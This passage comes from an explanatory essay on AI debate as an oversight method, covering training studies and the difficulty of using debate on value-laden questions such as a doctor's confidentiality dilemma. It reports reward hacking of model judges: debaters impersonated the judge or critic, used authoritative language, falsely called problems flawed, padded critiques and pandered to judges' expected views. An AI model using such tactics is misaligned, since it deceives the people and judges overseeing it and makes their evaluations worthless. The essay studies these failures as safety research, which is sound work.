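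They attribute the difference from the 2024 experiment to what the judges could already know. GPT-4-Turbo had never seen the QuALITY stories, so it started near 50% and could learn a lot from quotes. The facts about supersonic aircraft were probably in every model's training data, and if a judge already has the right answer, a debate can't improve it but can change it to a wrong one. This fits the DeepMind results for tasks without a hidden article. Most of the models without instructions still ended up more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues had found the same on COVID-19 claims, where models told to adopt the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after a debate and people reached 70.1%. But in the new study people gained more from debate than the models did, so researchers can't safely use model judges to predict how much debate will help people. This uncertainty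 also applies to the 2024 experiment, where the evidence that persuasiveness improves accuracy comes mostly from model judges.

### Training debaters to win

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by picking the best of several drafts. A developer who used debate to train a model would adjust the model itself, over many rounds, to win more debates. This creates a risk of judge hacking, where the model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right.

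The first results were favourable. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by having a model debate itself about QuALITY stories, which were hidden from the judge. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that judges were again more accurate with stronger debaters. He adds that the model judge in the 2024 experiment had believed consultants about 90% of the time, so the team trained a better-calibrated judge. Debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

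Judge hacking appeared once researchers dropped the hidden text and let models write their own answers. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), from Arcadia Alignment, sampled 50 solutions to each problem and selected those a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the solutions' win rate but lowered the share that were correct. On ARC puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a lone judge does not always fail. Adding a critic removed the decline on programming problems. Choosing the most persuasive critiques added almost nothing, which suggests that the benefit came from having a critic and depended little on how persuasive it was. The main tests used only 28 problems, and the paper acknowledges that they could have missed a small effect.

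Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) then ran full training at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is like RLHF except that a model supplies the verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition mathematics problems, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its work and was not updated during training. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

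In the debate version, the model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who reads it and writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers compared this with training Alice with the judge but without Bob, and with training her directly on the correct answers.

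| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about two points, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, since (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. After accuracy peaked, Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell when it faced the judge without Bob, but accuracy stayed close to the peak when Bob was present. This matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key could not see the peak and would not know when to stop training.

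When the judge worked alone, Alice hacked it in ways that had little to do with mathematics. Alice inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice largely dropped these tactics when it faced Bob, though it still took shortcuts.

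Bob also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, say that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The team therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Bob could still reason privately at any length. The limit kept training stable, but it may also have stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

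Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not worried about some of this, because they would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. If Bob lies and Alice responds by writing solutions that are harder to attack, the protocol has worked as intended. The danger is that Bob learns to defeat good solutions as easily as bad ones, because Alice's reward would then no longer indicate which were correct.

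In a further test, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob easily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but learned slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A model can therefore know that a solution is wrong and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique did keep the judge more reliable when the researchers weakened it by preventing it from reasoning at length, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals without training.

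These results narrow the claim that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. Having an opponent isn't enough to ensure that they do. When Alice faced the judge alone, persuasiveness rose and accuracy fell, as happened with the consultants in 2024. Adding an opponent prevented this only while the researchers limited what the opponent could write. Without a limit, accuracy still collapsed, even though both roles were learning to persuade and each had an opponent.

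The two experiments differ in ways that may matter. In the 2024 experiment, both debaters had the same word limit and wrote at the same time, so neither could win by writing more or by always replying last. In the other experiment, Bob always saw Alice's solution before replying and earned its reward by defeating that solution, even if it was correct. A more balanced game might not need such a tight limit, but the DeepMind team expects debate training to result in judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

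| Study | Part changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | No hidden text in six of nine tasks | Debate beat consultancy, but without a hidden text it gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | No hidden text, and a critic free to agree | Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge |
| Rahman and colleagues | Judges with prior beliefs | Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and did not improve with consultancy |
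| Carro and colleagues | No privileged text, with human and model judges | People improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, and models gave mixed results |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Debaters trained to win | Debate closed 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, with a limit on the critic's length |

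## Fuzzy and value-laden questions: what can be measured and what is argued

Every test so far used questions with known answers. A medical case can show what changes when there is no known answer. A patient with a few months to live has asked her doctor to keep the prognosis private. Her son, who is deciding whether to take a job abroad, asks the doctor how long she has. Should the doctor tell him?

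The filter in the 2024 experiment would reject this question, because it kept only questions on which every careful reader agreed. Suppose the researchers let it through and follow the rest of the design. They give two copies of a model the case notes, which the judge can't see. One copy argues that the doctor should tell the son, and quotes the son's remark that he would turn down the job if his mother were dying. The other argues for keeping the secret and quotes the patient's request. The program marks both quotes as verified. A judge who sees enough of the right quotes can work out the answer to a QuALITY question, but here the judge could read all the notes and still have to decide whether a promise to the patient outweighs her son's last chance to spend time with her.

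Quotes would still settle part of the dispute. If one debater said the patient was confused when she made the request, the notes might show that she was not. The debaters could also cite the law on confidentiality or a professional code. But a judge who simply follows the code has answered a question about what the code requires, much like the MMLU question about what Weber held.

Making the debaters more persuasive is no harder than it was for questions with a checkable answer. Each debater writes several drafts and uses the one the stand-in judge rates highest. Researchers can also rank debaters, although with a single question they would have to count the votes of many judges. If a debater wins 60% of votes when it argues for telling the son and 70% when it argues for privacy, its average win rate is 65%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 108 points.

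Judge accuracy, however, is undefined, because there is no accepted answer to compare the votes with. Suppose the share of judges who favour privacy rises from 60% to 75% as both debaters become more persuasive. Accuracy has risen by 15 points if privacy is the right answer, and fallen by 15 points, from 40% to 25%, if telling the son is right. If the answer depends on how a person weighs loyalty to the patient against the needs of the family, accuracy has neither risen nor fallen. The researchers therefore can't tell from the votes whether persuasion helped. They could rate the debaters separately on each side, but they would learn only which side is easier to argue to these judges.

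The two-answer format also leaves out the option many doctors would try first, asking the patient to reconsider. In the 2023 talk on debate, Bowman expected debates on open-ended questions would have to give models more freedom to choose which version of a claim they defend.

### A debate experiment on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran debates of this kind for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a year before their study of human and model judges. They collected 250 short moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

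Before some of the debates, the researchers asked a model which side it preferred to defend and described a fictional judge who would probably disagree with the model's belief. When the model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, for example, they described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the debaters, which was instructed to be objective. There was no hidden text, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

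The study had four main findings:

1. Models often abandoned their own belief and chose the side that the described judge would prefer. When the researchers gave no description, models rarely switched.
2. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. This happened in every pairing except one.
3. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.
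4. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant.

The researchers measured win rates, Elo ratings and the quality of individual arguments instead of accuracy. Some faults in a judge can be detected without an answer key. For example, the order of speaking has no bearing on what a doctor should do, so a judge who favours the last speaker is unreliable whatever the right answer is.

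The third finding is harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues take it as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They count a debater as lying when it argues against its own belief, even if that belief is false. An advantage for sincere debaters would therefore favour the truth only if their beliefs were mostly true.

The judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions. In debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of who was arguing, and the researchers infer that its prior views played a large part. If the five models mostly agreed about these dilemmas, a debater that defended its belief was also defending the answer the judge already preferred, which alone could produce the third finding.

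The last two findings also conflict, since models won more often with the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated lower. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they say it is unclear whether this holds for AI systems. These questions, unlike those in QuALITY, have no checkable answers, so the researchers could not test which measure went with more accurate verdicts and had no way to choose between the two.

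### The case for extending debate

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, whose 2026 training runs used mathematics problems, argue that developers can't confine themselves to verifiable tasks because nearly every task is partly fuzzy. Code should pass its tests, but it should also do what the user meant and be easy to maintain. Writing and open-ended research are fuzzy throughout. Training still needs a reward, and people can't supply it quickly when one attempt runs to millions of tokens. The team therefore expects developers to rely increasingly on models as judges. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each answer.

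Developers who are going to use a model judge anyway still have to choose whether to show it an opponent's argument before it decides. The mathematics results favour doing so, at least when the argument's length is limited. But a critic of a mathematical solution can point to a specific step that fails. A critic can do the same on some fuzzy tasks, for example by finding a function that nobody will be able to maintain. In the doctor's case, the critic might have only a different view of what matters. The DeepMind team lists fuzzy tasks as future work.

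Another argument for extending the results is that, on a value-laden question, the judge's target could be defined as whatever a person would conclude after hearing the best arguments on every side. Carro and colleagues note that the original debate proposal already named subjective and moral questions as a research topic.

A 2025 paper by the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar target for technical questions. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team imagines a process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on each line of dispute. This process would be far too large to run. A real debate follows one line, and the hope is that good debaters will reach the verdict the full process would have reached, much as a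 single game of Go gives evidence about who is the better player. The team hypothesises that the full process would give correct answers to the technical questions it covers. For a value-laden question, someone could go further and define the correct answer as the verdict of that process.

This definition gives judge accuracy a meaning again, but it doesn't supply an answer key, since nobody knows what judges would say after hearing everything. The answer may also differ between judges, because two people could hear every argument about the doctor and still disagree if one cares more about promises. Researchers could at least hold several fresh debates on the same question and see whether a judge's verdict settles. If it keeps changing, it is a poor guide to what the judge would finally conclude. A settled verdict would be better evidence, although the judge might have the same bias every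 time.

In 2023, Anthropic's debate researchers were aiming only at factual questions, and Bowman expected a successful debate to be "pretty close to a proof". If neither side made a complete case, the judge could leave the debate undecided, even if one side had argued much better. Under that rule, the doctor's question might never be decided.

The plan was to train judges on many subjects where researchers could check the answers, then have them judge debates in harder and less familiar ones. Bowman called it a big open question whether the skill would carry over. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic proposed testing this by training a judge and debaters on tasks with known answers, then letting the debaters practise on a new kind of task while the judge received no further training. The new task would also need reliable ground truth, either definitive answers or a large set of expert labels.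 Expert labels would allow some fuzzy tasks, but only those on which experts largely agree.

The same update also shows why known answers mattered in training. In early runs, debaters arguing for the wrong answer learned to open by saying that the other answer might look correct at first glance, because the judge favored this phrasing. This stopped when the researchers trained the judge on correct answers at the same time. They would have no correct answers to train it on for the doctor's question.

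### Objections and replies

Even when a fuzzy question has a right answer, people may be consistently wrong about it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, from those they consistently misjudge. As an example of the second kind, they cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted, despite a lack of evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Collecting more judgements tends to cancel out random mistakes but not shared ones. Training a model on flawed judgements leaves it with the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

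They are concerned with AI systems that do safety research, where someone has to decide how much an experiment reveals about whether the next system is safe. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier parts, but some of those parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Combining the parts also takes judgement. Ten studies might each suggest that a system is safe but rely on the same mistaken assumption, which would make them much weaker evidence together than they seem.

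Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original debate proposal, still think breaking up a question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of safety research. In the doctor's case, it would separate out questions such as whether the patient understood her prognosis and whether the son could postpone the job. But the conflict between her privacy and his interests would remain, and it is no easier to judge than the original question.

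Bowman was more hopeful about blind spots, arguing that careful judges would probably learn to avoid a fallacy if they lost several times and someone pointed it out each time. If some flaws in human reasoning were too deep for that, Bowman said, researchers shouldn't rely on debate at all, and science and democracy would be in trouble too. But judges can only learn this way if someone knows they were wrong. Practising on factual questions could perhaps make them less prone to general fallacies, though they would get no such correction about how to weigh a promise against a family's grief.

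UK AISI's safety case avoids part of the problem by covering only an AI system that does AI research inside a company and excluding questions that involve value judgements. The team expects people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions, and thinks moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research. The safety case also defines honesty as giving correct answers, a definition that would be hard to apply to the doctor's question. Even within this scope, the team expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. One suggestion is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased.

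A second objection is that a debater can steer a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe but choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also picks up a belief that nobody debated. The paper shows mathematically that a debater can keep passing on such side information over many rounds with little effect on its chance of winning. It doesn't show that framing leads judges to wrong verdicts. On a value-laden question, though, the emphasis may decide the verdict itself. A judge who first reads about the son's grief may see the case differently from one who first reads about the patient's trust in her doctor.

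An opponent can supply whatever the first debater played down. Holland and colleagues also propose, as a partial remedy, letting the opponent challenge a debater whose statements lean the same way over many rounds, even if each statement is accurate enough to pass on its own. This gives the judge more work. It also measures the lean against a reference human judgement, and on a value-laden question people may disagree about what that reference should be.

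Readers of Cotra's 2021 proposal raised an older objection, that human feedback rewards answers for looking good. One reader thought that any project measuring its success entirely by human feedback was doomed, and that such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations. This reader saw sandwiching as an attempt to deal with the problem, as long as training used no expert data, but saw an 80% chance that it would need major conceptual progress before it could work across domains. Cotra agreed that expert data should be kept out of training, and replied that attempts at sandwiching might produce that progress.

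Another reader doubted that sandwiching made sense for moral questions. Suppose most of the non-experts oppose abortion and most of the experts support a right to it. If sandwiching leads the non-experts to the experts' answers, it has changed their position, but neither group was necessarily wrong. The first reader replied that such disputes matter less for safety than values that nearly everyone shares but rarely mentions. For example, someone who asks for a fusion power plant presumably wants one that nobody can easily turn into a bomb.

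This reply narrows the problem considerably. If almost everyone would agree on a question once they understood the facts, their agreement can serve as a rough answer key. The main difficulty is then getting people to notice what matters, and a debater could help with that by pointing out the danger in the power plant's design. The doctor's question is harder because people can understand all the facts and still disagree.

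### Substitutes for an answer key

To test debate on fuzzy tasks, researchers need something to score it against. The most direct substitute for a checkable answer is expert labels, which were also the final check in Cotra's design. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, so that researchers can measure how much a method helps the non-experts.

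A set of labels records what one group of experts thinks, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks. If judges scored badly against the labels, the method might have failed, or the labels might partly reflect those experts' tastes.

This second possibility is more serious for value-laden questions. If researchers scored the doctor's case against the views of medical ethicists, a higher score would mean that judges agreed more with the ethicists, but a panel of patients' relatives might have given the case the opposite label.

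The DeepMind team proposes using a stronger model as the reference. Researchers would train a smaller model with a small judge, then have a more powerful judge, not used in training, score the results. If the small judge's approval kept rising while the stronger judge's fell, that would be a sign of judge hacking. This is much cheaper than collecting expert labels, and researchers could first test the stronger judge on mathematics problems with known answers.

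But two models with similar training may have the same weaknesses, so an argument that fools one could also fool the other and raise both scores. Bowkis and colleagues warn about such correlated errors. Good results in mathematics wouldn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere, and a stronger model's answer to the doctor's question would be only another opinion.

For some fuzzy tasks, researchers can wait for the outcome or use one that the model hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The model would have to judge which experiment to run or what a result implied, and the researchers would already know how the project turned out. A known outcome is a better check than expert opinion, because later evidence can show that the experts were wrong too. The test could still mislead if researchers used only projects that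 reached a clear result, since those may have been easier to judge. A good decision can also turn out badly by luck.

Cotra had suggested a similar use of hindsight for stock-picking in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, but only as a check on other methods. She thought it would be "scary" to rely entirely on medium- and long-run outcomes to train systems more capable than people. Hindsight is also little help with the doctor's question. If the doctor tells the son, the son may come home and be grateful, and his mother may feel betrayed. People could agree on these outcomes and still disagree about whether the doctor was right.
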